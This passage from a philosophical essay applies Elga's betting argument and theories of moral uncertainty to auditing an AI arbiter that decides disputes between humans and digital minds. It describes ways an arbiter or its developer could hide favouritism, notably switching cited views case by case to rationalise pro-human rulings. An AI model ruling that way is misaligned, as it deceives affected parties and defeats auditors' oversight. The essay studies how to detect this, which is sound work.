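A different argument for consistency appeals to rationality. Many philosophers think that a person with vague evidence should have a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates this with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, so a range such as 10% to 80% seems more reasonable than 54%.

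Elga argues that such ranges lead to bad decisions. Let H be any claim to which a person gives a range of 10% to 80%. She is offered bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B:

| Choice | Result if H is true | Result if H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Accept only B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Accept both | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |

She knows that both bets are coming, cares only about money, and won't change her mind about H between them. If the probability of H is p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p on average and bet B is worth 25p − 10. She should therefore refuse A if p is above 60% and refuse B if p is below 40%.

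Her range includes 80%, at which bet A has an expected loss of $5, and 10%, at which bet B has an expected loss of $7.50. If any probability in her range can justify a choice, she may refuse A and then refuse B. She would then get nothing, although accepting both bets would have earned her $5 whether or not H was true. Nobody with a single probability p would refuse both, because refusing A requires p to be above 60% and refusing B requires it to be below 40%.

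Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has precise probabilities. On his view, two people with the same evidence might still rationally have different probabilities, as long as each person's are precise. The joint test similarly admits several moral views but requires each arbiter to keep to one of them.

### From bets to rulings

We can apply Elga's argument to an arbiter by replacing the range of probabilities with a range of moral views and the two bets with two cases. "Worse whatever happens" then becomes "worse according to every admissible view".

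Suppose again that the admissible views are prioritarian, with every weight k from 1 to 10 allowed for the worse-off side's gain. The human is worse off in both case 1 and case 5. In case 1, the human would gain 2 and the digital mind 10. In case 5, the human would gain 4 and the digital mind 5. If the arbiter rules for the human in case 1 and for the digital mind in case 5, each ruling has an admissible k that supports it, but no single k supports both.

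For any k, the two rulings together are worth 2k + 5. The opposite rulings would have been worth 4k + 10, which is twice as much. The opposite rulings are therefore better under every view in the family, including the views the arbiter relied on.

This happens because the arbiter followed each view in the case where less was at stake according to that view. With k = 1, the better ruling is worth 8 more than the other in case 1 but only 1 more in case 5. With k = 10, it is worth 10 more in case 1 and 35 more in case 5. The arbiter followed k = 10 in case 1 and k = 1 in case 5, so it secured the 10 but gave up the 35 under k = 10, and secured the 1 but gave up the 8 under k = 1.

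The argument doesn't work for a single mirror pair. In cases 1 and 2, ruling for the human both times has a value of 2k + 10. Always ruling for the side with the larger gain has a value of 20, which is better only if k is below 5. Always ruling for the worse-off side has a value of 4k, which is better only if k is above 5. So no alternative is better on every view. On each of these views, the same amount is at stake in both cases of a mirror pair, so trading one case for the other gains nothing.

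Elga's argument works again if we add cases 5 and 6. Ruling for the human in all four cases is worth 6k + 15, and ruling for the digital minds in cases 1 and 6 instead would raise this to 8k + 20. But a mirror pair is some of the clearest evidence of favouritism an auditor can have, and Elga's argument can't show what is wrong with ruling for the human in both cases of the pair.

The analogy is also weak because Elga's bettor loses her own money, while an arbiter's rulings affect different people. The digital mind that loses case 1 would get nothing from a better ruling in case 5, so a higher total may be little comfort to any particular party. Under some moral views, gains and losses also can't be summed across cases. On a strict entitlement view, respecting one person's property can't make up for the wrong of taking another's, so there may be no total to compare.

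The bettor also knows both bets in advance, but an arbiter rarely knows which cases will come next. So it can't plan a good combination of rulings and has to rely on a fixed view or its past rulings. This probably strengthens the case for consistency.

### Permission to switch

Elga's argument depends on the premise that refusing both bets is irrational. He says he has no further argument for this and invites readers to imagine someone who refuses both. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that too much depends on the premise to accept it on this basis.

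The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected the premise. According to Elga, Levi held that a rational agent need not use the same probabilities in two separate decisions. Levi thought this follows once we allow people to be undecided, and that requiring the same probabilities would make their judgements too rigid over time.

Under Levi's own rule, a choice is "E-admissible" if it is best according to at least one of the functions the agent considers permissible. These functions can assign values as well as probabilities to outcomes, so the rule also covers moral disagreement. In a dispute with two possible winners, the rule is the same as the case-by-case test.

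The rule is more demanding when a compromise is possible. Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, imagines two allied leaders, George and Tony, who must agree on a policy for the Iraq War. George scores staying the course at 1 and leaving at once at 0, and Tony does the reverse. Both score a phased withdrawal somewhere in between. If both score it below 0.5, no weighted average of their scores ranks it first, so the rule forbids it. If both score it above 0.5, it ranks first when their scores are weighted equally, and Levi would permit it.

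An arbiter that can divide a block of electricity faces the same kind of choice. Levi's rule would forbid a split that leaves the house too cold to live in and the digital minds switched off for most of the year, if that split scores below half on each side's view. But the rule applies to one ruling at a time and does not cover how rulings fit together.

Sarah Moss defends people who refuse both bets in a different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, she compares Elga's problem to a moral dilemma. On her account, a person with imprecise beliefs can settle on one permissible state of mind when she acts, then change her mind and settle on another. Similarly, someone torn between duty to her family and duty to her country might decide to stay at home one day and to enlist the next, without being irrational on either day.

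Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. In their view, a person deciding on bet B should make the best choice she can at that point, and it doesn't help her to know that a different pair of choices would have been better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, they also object that if Elga's reasoning were right, a similar argument would show that no goods are incommensurable. Two goods are incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good, as some people think is true of a career in music and one in law.

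A person with a range of probabilities can also avoid the bad outcome by following the "maximin" rule, which chooses the option with the best worst-case expected value. If she has accepted bet A, accepting B guarantees her $5, while refusing B has a worst case of −$5, so she will accept it. If she has refused A, accepting B has a worst case of −$7.50, so she will refuse it too. Because she can foresee this, she is effectively choosing between $5 and nothing, and accepts both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that maximin escapes his argument, but notes that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

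Maximin would be a strange rule for an arbiter. The bettor refuses each bet alone but accepts both together, so a party before a maximin arbiter could win or lose because of an unrelated dispute on the docket. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues more generally that people with imprecise probabilities bet in unstable and unpredictable ways. That may be tolerable for a private bettor, but people who plan around an arbiter's rulings need some idea of what they will be.

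### Particularism and pluralism

Moral particularists reject the joint test for another reason. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, denies that moral judgement depends on a supply of general principles. He argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but it stops being a reason if you learn that he stole it from the library.

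On this account, need might matter a lot in a dispute over electricity and very little in one over a research grant, and there might be no formula for how its importance varies. An arbiter with excellent judgement could then fail the audit against every view on the auditor's list, because all of those views give need the same role in every case.

But even particularists generally accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In a mirror pair, the only difference is which party is human and which is digital. A particularist who rules for the human both times has to argue that being human matters in itself, at least in these two cases. Particularism is therefore a good reason to be cautious about failures found by comparing cases 1 and 5, but it is a much weaker defense of an arbiter that fails on cases 1 and 2.

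Marmor's objection is political. If reasonable people hold conflicting moral views, a state that insisted on perfect coherence would have to adopt one view and impose it on everyone else. He also thinks that law often becomes incoherent for good reasons. Legislatures compromise, an environmental agency has different goals from other agencies, and a new government leaves many of the old government's laws in place out of respect for the people who lost the election.

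Marmor restricts this argument to legislation and says that judges might still have good reasons to seek coherence. An arbiter that switches views hasn't struck a bargain between parties or won an election. Still, his worry about winners taking everything has some merit, because if the arbiter always follows the welfare view W, supporters of the entitlement view E will disagree with its rulings in cases 1 to 4 and in every similar later case.

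A developer could share power between moral views, without any arbiter switching views, by using several arbiters that each follow one view and assigning cases to them at random. The auditor would then test each arbiter's record separately. Without random assignment, the developer could send each case to whichever arbiter would favour humans.

### What an arbiter owes the parties

Levi, Moss, and Bradley and Steele all discuss what it is rational for one agent to do. An arbiter also has to treat the parties as equals, and if it switches views between cases, the losing parties have a complaint that Elga's bettor could never have against herself. The digital mind that lost its computing time to the surgical patient can say that it would have won under the rule that protected the retired man, and the ten digital minds that lost to the retired man can say that they would have won under the rule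 that helped the patient.

An arbiter that had followed either view throughout could answer these complaints by telling each losing party that anyone in the same position, human or digital, would have lost. Some losers would still think the view was wrong, but none could say the arbiter had denied them a rule it applied to others. This argument also covers mirror pairs, because the digital minds that lose cases 1 and 2 can each point to the other case and ask why the human won both times.

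Levi's permission to switch views doesn't extend to an arbiter. He may be right that an arbiter which switches is perfectly rational, but the parties object that switching is unfair. Bradley and Steele's point about looking forward doesn't extend to an arbiter either. The bettor can ignore her earlier choice because nobody else has a stake in it, while the people who lost an arbiter's earlier cases are owed an explanation. Incommensurable values make it harder to say which view an arbiter should choose, but they don't justify choosing a different one for the next party.

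The change of role also makes it worth reconsidering a proposal that Elga rejects. Under this proposal, a person may choose freely at first, but her later choices must fit the earlier ones, so someone who refused bet A would have to accept bet B. Elga objects using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B has the same consequences for her whether or not she was offered bet A before, so he thinks her past choice can't change what is rational now.

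Unlike Sally, an arbiter should care how its rulings compare. It can start with every admissible view and, after each ruling, strike out those that conflict with it. In the six-case example with views W, N (need) and E, a ruling for the human in case 1 strikes out W. A ruling for the digital mind in case 2 fits both remaining views, and a ruling for the digital mind in case 3 strikes out E. From then on the arbiter has to follow N. This approach gives the arbiter some of the freedom that Levi wanted, but only until one view remains.

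### Announced changes of view

Moss's point about changing one's mind still partly holds. An arbiter might hear a new argument, or realise that its view has consequences it can't defend, and conclude it has been wrong. Elga's argument doesn't count against this, because he assumes the bettor's opinion stays the same throughout.

Dworkin's view seems to require an arbiter to follow its earlier decisions, since integrity requires a state to respect its existing commitments even when they may be mistaken. Waldron thinks Dworkin never properly explained why equality should require us to stand by decisions we now think wrong, rather than apply better principles consistently from now on. Westmoreland similarly argues that justice requires the same action today as yesterday only because that action is right, not because of loyalty to the past. On this view, justice would not require an arbiter to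 repeat an error it has found.

A change of view is legitimate if the arbiter announces it before hearing the cases it will decide under the new view, explains it with reasons that don't depend on who will benefit, and applies it to both sides from then on. The arbiter should also give some notice. Marmor points out that people adjust their behaviour to the law and that sudden changes are disruptive. A sudden change by the arbiter would likewise disrupt the plans of people who signed contracts because it had always upheld such contracts.

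Even an announced change of view is hard on those who lost just before it. If the arbiter adopts the benefit view a week after ruling for the retired man, the ten digital minds have lost a year of life under a rule the arbiter no longer follows. It could reopen recent cases in which the resource still exists, such as an unspent grant, but it can't give back electricity that has already heated a house.

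An auditor can allow for innocent changes by dividing the record into periods at the announced dates and running the joint test on each period separately. This makes the test easier to pass, as the six-case example with W, N and E shows:

| When the arbiter may change its view | Records that pass, out of 64 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 4.7% |
| Once, after case 4 | 6 | 9.4% |
| Twice, after cases 2 and 4 | 8 | 12.5% |
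| Once, at any point the developer picks afterwards | 17 | 26.6% |
| After every case | 64 | 100% |

If the arbiter may change its view after every case, the joint test becomes the case-by-case test. The test is also much more lenient if the developer can pick the date of a change after seeing the rulings than if the date is fixed in advance, and the gap widens for longer records. With three views, 20 cases and four changes on fixed dates, at most 3⁵ = 243 of the 1,048,576 possible records pass, or about 0.02%. If the developer can choose up to four dates after seeing the rulings, as many as 20% might pass.

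Each period should therefore contain enough contested cases to test the arbiter, and no announced change of view should fall between the two cases of a mirror pair. Otherwise, an arbiter that moved from E to W after case 3 could rule for the human in both cases 3 and 4 and still pass. If every pair stays within one period, an arbiter that always rules for the human fails however often it changes its view, because W, N and E each give the human only one win per pair.

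With real disputes, the auditor may wait months for enough cases. Test cases are quicker, because the auditor can give the arbiter the whole set again after every announced change. The auditor can do the same when a developer replaces the underlying model with a new version, which may have different moral views even if nobody intended it. If the developer doesn't disclose the update, the auditor should treat the rulings before and after it as one period, since the parties couldn't have known that the rules had changed.

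## Arbiters that hedge between moral views

An arbiter can fail the joint test without switching views. It may be unsure which moral view is correct and give some weight to several in every case.

Suppose an arbiter in the six-case example gives W (welfare), N (need) and E (entitlement) equal weight and rules for the side that most of them favour. N and E outvote W in cases 1 and 2, W and N outvote E in cases 3 and 4, and W and E outvote N in cases 5 and 6. The resulting record, HDDHDH, matches each view in only four of the six cases, and 77% of coin-flipping arbiters would score at least as well. The arbiter fails the joint test even though it followed one rule throughout and each side won one case in every mirror pair.

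Failing this arbiter in an audit seems wrong, because uncertainty is a sensible response to the disagreements about digital minds. Philosophers have proposed several methods for acting under moral uncertainty, and these require different audits.

### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The best-known method is "maximizing expected choiceworthiness", which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it. For each option, the arbiter multiplies the choiceworthiness under each moral theory by the arbiter's credence in that theory, meaning its degree of belief between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total.

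MacAskill and colleagues give an example that is close to an arbiter's work. Susan has a drug that could help a human and a chimpanzee, and she thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare matters a great deal or not at all. Giving the whole drug to either patient is right under one view and extremely wrong under the other, while splitting it is slightly wrong under both. They think she should split it, although she is certain this is not the best option.

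Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, gives figures for a choice of this kind:

| Option | Value under theory 1 (credence 0.51) | Value under theory 2 (credence 0.49) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0.2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | −10 | 10 | −0.2 |

Option B wins easily, though neither theory ranks it first. If an arbiter split a block of electricity for this reason, that single ruling would fail even the case-by-case test.

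The main argument for the method is that people often can't tell moral uncertainty from factual uncertainty. In another example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to find out before she could decide whether to eat chicken. Since expected value is the standard way to handle factual uncertainty, MacAskill and colleagues conclude that it should also be the default for moral uncertainty. An arbiter's moral and factual doubts about a digital mind are probably just as hard to tell apart.

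Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, question the analogy with gambling. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but there may be no common unit for utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing. They also think someone torn between moral theories should look for a good compromise, which may differ from the best gamble.

### The mixture test

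An arbiter that maximizes expected choiceworthiness with fixed credences follows a mixture, a view formed by adding up the valuations of several admissible views with fixed weights. The auditor can therefore run the mixture test, which repeats the joint test with all mixtures added to the admissible set.

For each view v and case i, let dᵥ(i) be the value under v of the option that the arbiter chose, minus the value of the option that it rejected. This number is positive if v supports the ruling and negative if v opposes it. A record passes the mixture test if there are weights wᵥ such that:

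- every wᵥ is at least 0, and the weights sum to 1
- Σᵥ wᵥ dᵥ(i) > 0 for every case i

Linear programming can't handle strict inequalities directly, so the auditor adds a margin t. The program finds the weights that maximize t while keeping Σᵥ wᵥ dᵥ(i) ≥ t for every case i. The record passes if the maximum t is positive.

Suppose every view has the same amount at stake in every case, so that each dᵥ(i) is either 1 or −1. For the record HDDHDH, cases 1 and 2 require N and E together to outweigh W, so W's weight must be below one half. The other cases put the same limit on E and N. Any weights that keep all three views below one half fit the record, and equal weights give the largest margin, 1/3.

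Adding mixtures reduces the audit's power very little here. When three views disagree about two possible winners, one view is always alone against the other two, and it prevails only if its weight is above one half. At most one view can have that much weight. The mixtures therefore allow four of the 64 records: the three that passed before and HDDHDH. With equal stakes, no more than four records could pass even with a thousand contested cases.

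A few more records can pass when the stakes are unequal. Suppose W's stake is the difference between the two sides' gains, which is 8 in cases 1 and 2, 3 in cases 3 and 4, and 1 in cases 5 and 6, while N and E still have a stake of 1 in every case. Six records now pass. The two additions are DHDHHD, which is the record of a prioritarian who gives the worse-off side moderate extra weight, and DHHDDH.

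The VC dimension gives a limit for longer records. Mixtures of three views have a VC dimension of at most 3, and mixtures of six views at most 6, so an auditor who admits many views and all their mixtures needs more cases.

It seems best to ask the developer beforehand whether the arbiter follows one view or hedges. Auditors should apply the joint test to an arbiter that is supposed to follow W, since allowing mixtures would excuse some of its mistakes. Passing the mixture test shows only that some fixed weights fit the record, and those weights may favour one side.

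### Rulings that every view would reverse

A failure on the mixture test has a useful interpretation, which comes from a result in linear algebra called a theorem of the alternative. For any record, exactly one of these statements is true:

- There are weights that make a mixture support every ruling.
- There is a bundle of rulings that no admissible view prefers to its reversal. In symbols, there are numbers yᵢ, none negative and not all 0, such that Σᵢ yᵢ dᵥ(i) ≤ 0 for every view v.

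The number yᵢ is how many times case i counts in the bundle. The two statements can't both be true. If a mixture supports every ruling, it gives every bundle of those rulings a positive total. But a mixture's total is a weighted average of the separate views' totals, so it can't be positive when those totals are all 0 or less. Proving that one of the statements must be true is harder, but the auditor doesn't need the proof in practice. When linear programming finds no suitable weights, the solution of its "dual" problem provides the bundle.

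Take the arbiter that always rules for the human, again with equal stakes. Its rulings in cases 2, 3 and 5 form such a bundle:

| View | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| N | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| E | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Each view opposes two of the three rulings, so supporters of each view would rather see the digital mind win all three cases. The developer can't defend the rulings as a hedge, because no hedge between these views would produce them. The arbiter has made the same kind of mistake as someone who refuses both of Elga's bets.

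When stakes differ, some cases may have to count more than once. If W's stakes are the differences in gains, W's total for cases 2, 3 and 5 is 8 − 3 − 1 = 4, so W prefers the bundle as it stands. If case 2 counts once and cases 3 and 5 count three times each, W's total is −4 and the other two views' totals are −1 each, so all three would reverse the bundle.

This interpretation assumes that value adds up across cases, which is false on a strict entitlement view. If E is such a view, the auditor can still report that no fixed weights fit the record, but not that the opposite rulings would be better on every view.

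The test also assumes that ties do not count as support. Suppose the record contains only cases 1 and 2 and the human won both. With equal stakes, a mixture that gives W exactly half the weight is indifferent in both cases. If indifference counted as support, an arbiter could claim this mixture and rule for the human in every tie. An arbiter that faces a real tie can announce it and flip a coin in public, and the auditor can leave the case out.

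If the admissible views give no weight to which party is human, ruling for the human in both cases of a mirror pair always fails the stricter rule. The bundle's total is then exactly 0 under each view, so no view ranks the bundle above or below its reversal.

### Comparing value across theories

An arbiter that hedges has to put different theories' values on one scale. This is difficult because each theory's unit of value is arbitrary. Multiplying all of a theory's values by ten leaves its ranking of options and gambles unchanged, but gives it ten times as much influence when the arbiter adds the theories' values together.

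In the six-case example, suppose an arbiter has equal credence in W, N and E, and treats a point of need or entitlement as worth s units of well-being. In case 1, W favors the digital mind by 8 units, while N and E together favor the human by 2s, so the human wins if s is above 4. In cases 3 to 6, N and E cancel out and the ruling follows W. The arbiter's record is HDDHDH if s is above 4 and identical to W's if s is below 4. Two arbiters with the same credences can therefore rule differently if they use different values of s.

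Setting the scale by something on which two theories agree can give different exchange rates in different cases. MacAskill and colleagues try this approach with utilitarianism and a prioritarian theory that takes the square root of the years a person lives. Under both theories, saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one, so one could treat saving a life as equally valuable under both. Suppose a drug would give Annie nine more years. If she is 16, saving her is worth 25 − 16 = 9 under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under the prioritarian theory, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If she is 64, the values are 9 and about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units.

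A badly chosen scale can also make one theory determine every decision. MacAskill and colleagues cite Brian Hedden's example comparing total utilitarianism with average utilitarianism, which aims for the highest average well-being. In the example, a policy raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halves average well-being. If one unit of total well-being counts the same as one unit of average well-being, a person should support the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999% confident in average utilitarianism. An arbiter that dealt with digital minds would often face this problem, because copying can increase their population quickly.

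Two theories seem easier to compare when they differ on only one issue. If two versions of utilitarianism agree about humans and only one counts animals, it is natural to say that saving a human life is worth the same under both. An arbiter could likewise compare two welfare views that differ only in whether they count digital minds.

But even this comparison can lead to extreme results. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. An arbiter with a tiny credence that some program is conscious might similarly award almost everything to its trillions of copies. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether such "fanaticism" is a mistake.

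The mixture test avoids much of this, because the auditor doesn't need to know the exchange rate. If someone multiplies all of N's values by ten, the program can divide N's weight by ten relative to the others, and the same records pass. The auditor only needs to know, for each view, how much is at stake in one case compared with another. Some theories don't provide even that. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, without saying how large the gaps are. For such a theory, the auditor can set every stake to 1.

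The exchange rate matters again if the auditor wants to check an arbiter's stated credences or limit the weight of a controversial view. A rule that "humans first" may have at most 20% of the weight means little until someone specifies the units. The developer should therefore publish each view's weight and scale.

### Favourite theories and votes

An arbiter could avoid comparisons by acting only on its favourite theory, the one it has the most credence in. If the favourite never changes, every ruling follows one view, and the ordinary joint test is the right audit.

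Ties between theories complicate this. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a man divided equally between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman's version of the favourite-theory rule prevents this by considering which tied theory he violated most recently. With two tied theories, he must keep following the one he followed when they first disagreed, so the joint test still works.

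Under the same version, when the favourite theory is indifferent between two options, the arbiter follows the next most credible theory. A record of such decisions can fail the joint test, because the auditor doesn't count indifference as support. It passes the mixture test, because the program can give the second theory a weight so small that it only breaks ties.

A more serious problem is how to count theories. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ only slightly in how much priority they give the worse off. Utilitarianism is her favourite theory, though she is 98% sure that some kind of prioritarianism is correct. A developer could choose an arbiter's favourite theory by splitting its rivals into many similar versions. The auditor therefore needs the list of theories and the credence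 in each before the arbiter's first ruling.

Voting between theories uses all of the arbiter's credences. When there are two possible winners, the one with more total credence behind it wins. This is a mixture in which every stake is 1, so the auditor can run the mixture test with those values.

When there are more options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. In the simplest version, an option gets one point from a theory for each option ranked below it, and the arbiter weights the points by credence. Their example is about hiring one of three applicants, but the same figures fit a dispute in which the arbiter may also split the resource:

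| Credence | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Split | Human | Digital mind |
| 30% | Human | Digital mind | Split |
| 40% | Digital mind | Split | Human |

If each percentage point of credence counts as one vote, the digital mind wins with a score of 110, ahead of the split with 100 and the human with 90. If splitting is impossible, the human wins by 60 to 40, so removing the split changes the winner even though the split wasn't winning.

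MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this. Voting theorists dislike the Borda rule because voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, but a moral theory can't misreport anything. However, a developer can decide whether to include the split among the options. An auditor should therefore require a published rule for which options the arbiter considers, and record all of those options in each case. The mixture test then works with Borda scores in place of values.

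Other voting methods are harder to audit. The Simpson–Kramer method picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. In a military example from *Moral Uncertainty*, raising the credence in one theory from 1/16 to 1/4 replaces the winner with an option that the theory ranks lower. MacAskill and colleagues reject the method for this reason. No single linear program can search for credences that fit such a record, so the auditor would need to know the credences in advance and recompute every vote.

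### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt model moral theories as parties to a negotiation. Let uᵢ be the value of an option under theory i, dᵢ the value of what would happen without an agreement, and pᵢ the credence in the theory. With two theories, the arbiter chooses the option that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

This is a version of the Nash bargaining solution from economics. The arbiter doesn't need to compare values across theories, because multiplying one theory's values by ten multiplies the product by the same factor for every option. It does need to know what would happen without an agreement, which has no obvious answer because the negotiation is only a metaphor. One proposal is to use the worst available result for each theory. Under this proposal, if two theories disagree about which of two options is better, the solution is a lottery that gives each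 theory's preferred option a probability equal to the credence in that theory.

The result can also depend on whether the arbiter settles cases separately or together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving $1 million to homeless people and spending it on preventing human extinction. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and a common-sense theory:

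| Choices | Value under utilitarianism | Value under common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she takes the choices one at a time, she should flip a coin for each. If she takes them together, she should let two die and give the money to prevent extinction, because she then follows each theory on the issue that matters most under it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence on how choices are grouped against bargaining, and tentatively prefer a version of expected choiceworthiness.

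For an audit, cases that an arbiter settles together form a batch. When the solution for a batch is a definite set of rulings rather than a lottery, there are weights under which no other set of rulings does better, so apart from ties, the batch should pass the mixture test. Each theory's weight is proportional to pᵢ/(uᵢ − dᵢ) at the solution, so a theory that has gained little gets more weight. In Jenny's case the weights are equal. Different batches may need different weights, so the auditor should test each batch separately. The developer should fix the batches and the no-agreement outcome beforehand, so that it can't later group the cases in whatever way makes the record pass.

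### Shares, lotteries and parliaments

Lloyd gives each moral theory control of a share of the resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in it. In his main example, a banker has 60% credence in a theory that favours donating to global health and 40% in one that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. If, on each theory, the favoured cause is five times as good per dollar as the other, maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires her to give everything to global health. Lloyd finds it more appropriate to split the money 60/40, as his approach does. When the options are indivisible, a lottery gives each theory a fair chance to decide.

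Simple shares can be wasteful, so Lloyd lets the theories trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of Jane, who is equally torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she splits her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Both theories rate malaria nets as better than nothing, so when Kaczmarek and colleagues have the theories bargain from the equal split, all the money goes to nets.

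A separate lottery for each case can be wasteful in the same way. If an arbiter draws W, N or E at random for each of the six cases, with equal chances, the human has a 1 in 27 chance of winning cases 2, 3 and 5, the bundle that all three views would reverse.

In a moral parliament, the arbiter imagines delegates for each theory, in proportion to its credence in that theory, who debate, negotiate and vote. In the version by Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, the vote uses proportional chances, so a proposal with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. This gives even a small group of delegates some bargaining power.

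Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed an AI version with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate writes an answer, and the others revise it in turn. The delegates operate on the premise that the answer will be chosen with proportional chances, but the system picks the one with the highest credence-weighted score. This final step is a mixture, so an auditor who had the delegates' scores could use the mixture test. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring, on 20 questions, and its error was 57.3% lower than with simple prompting.

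Resource shares and real proportional chances both require some view-switching, which an auditor can't judge fairly with either the joint test or the mixture test. The arbiter that draws W, N or E for each of the six cases can produce any of the 64 records. It fails the joint test about 93% of the time and, with equal stakes, the mixture test about 85% of the time. A dishonest arbiter could also defend any record by claiming that the draws produced it.

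The rule for switching therefore has to be public before the first case. For a lottery, the developer should publish each view's chance of selection. Someone the developer doesn't control should make the draw after the facts are settled, because an arbiter that draws in private could repeat the draw until it got a preferred result. The auditor then checks every ruling against the view drawn.

If the arbiter gives each view a share of the resources, the auditor should check that each view controlled the promised fraction and that a fixed rule decided which view governed which case. If the arbiter allows trades between views, the developer should also publish the method for calculating them so that the auditor can repeat the calculation. A losing party might still dislike the rule, but could see that the arbiter hadn't chosen the view to favor the winner.

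### Changing the weights

If a hedging arbiter may choose new weights for every case, it can put all the weight on whichever view supports its ruling. The mixture test then becomes the same as the case-by-case test.

Allowing only small changes to the weights doesn't solve this. With equal stakes, the human wins case 1 if W's weight is 49% and case 2 if it is 51%. An arbiter near the tipping point can therefore favour the human in both cases of a mirror pair by changing the weight so slightly that it looks like rounding.

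Weights can vary for good reasons. New evidence about consciousness might change an arbiter's credences, and the auditor can treat this like an announced change of view. Some methods also recalculate the weights for every decision. When nobody can compare the theories' values, MacAskill and colleagues give the theories an equal say by rescaling each theory's values to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. They tentatively prefer to calculate the variance over only the options in the decision at hand, because nobody could survey every conceivable option. In a dispute with two options, every theory that isn't indifferent then has the same stake, so W has no more influence in case 1, where the gains are 2 and 10, than in case 5, where they are 4 and 5.

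With more options, someone can change the weights by adding a proposal that has no chance of winning. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between a utilitarian theory that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The table uses their figures and assumes equal credences. For simplicity, it rescales each theory's values to run from 0 to 1, a method suggested by Ted Lockhart:

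| Proposal | All creatures | Humans only | Total without rat experiments | Total with rat experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| Painful experiments on rats | −50 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

Without the proposal for rat experiments, eradicating the disease wins. Adding that proposal makes the differences between the others look small under the theory that counts all creatures, so cash for poor communities wins instead. Equalizing the variance leads to the same reversal. A developer could exploit this reversal against digital minds by adding an option that would be terrible for them.

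Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only after removing any option for which another is at least as good under every theory and better under at least one. The rat experiments then no longer affect the result.

Developers should publish the formula for the weights in advance, and it shouldn't depend on which party is human. Both cases of a mirror pair then get the same weights. With views such as W, N and E, an arbiter that always rules for the human therefore fails under any such formula.

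## Favouritism that moves between views from case to case

An arbiter that favours humans could rule for the human in all six cases and write a respectable opinion for each, citing need in case 1, welfare in case 2, entitlement in case 3, and so on. It would pick the winner based on who the parties are, search the admissible set for a view that agrees, which it can always find in a contested case, and present that view as its reason.

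A party who reads only her own ruling can't detect this favouritism, because the view it cites is reasonable, the facts may be accurate, and the conclusion follows from both. The arbiter need not be lying in any ordinary sense, since psychologists have reported that people reason this way and sincerely deny it.

### Experiments on people

In experiments published in 2005, Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate male and female applicants for police chief. Some applicants had street experience and others had formal education. The applicant's sex made no difference to how people rated these strengths, but they tended to consider whichever qualifications the man had more important for the job. In another experiment, evaluators who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex did not discriminate.

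A check of the evaluators' factual findings would have found no errors, because the bias was in their criteria. An arbiter would be biased in the same way if it measured both sides' gains accurately and then decided whether gains matter.

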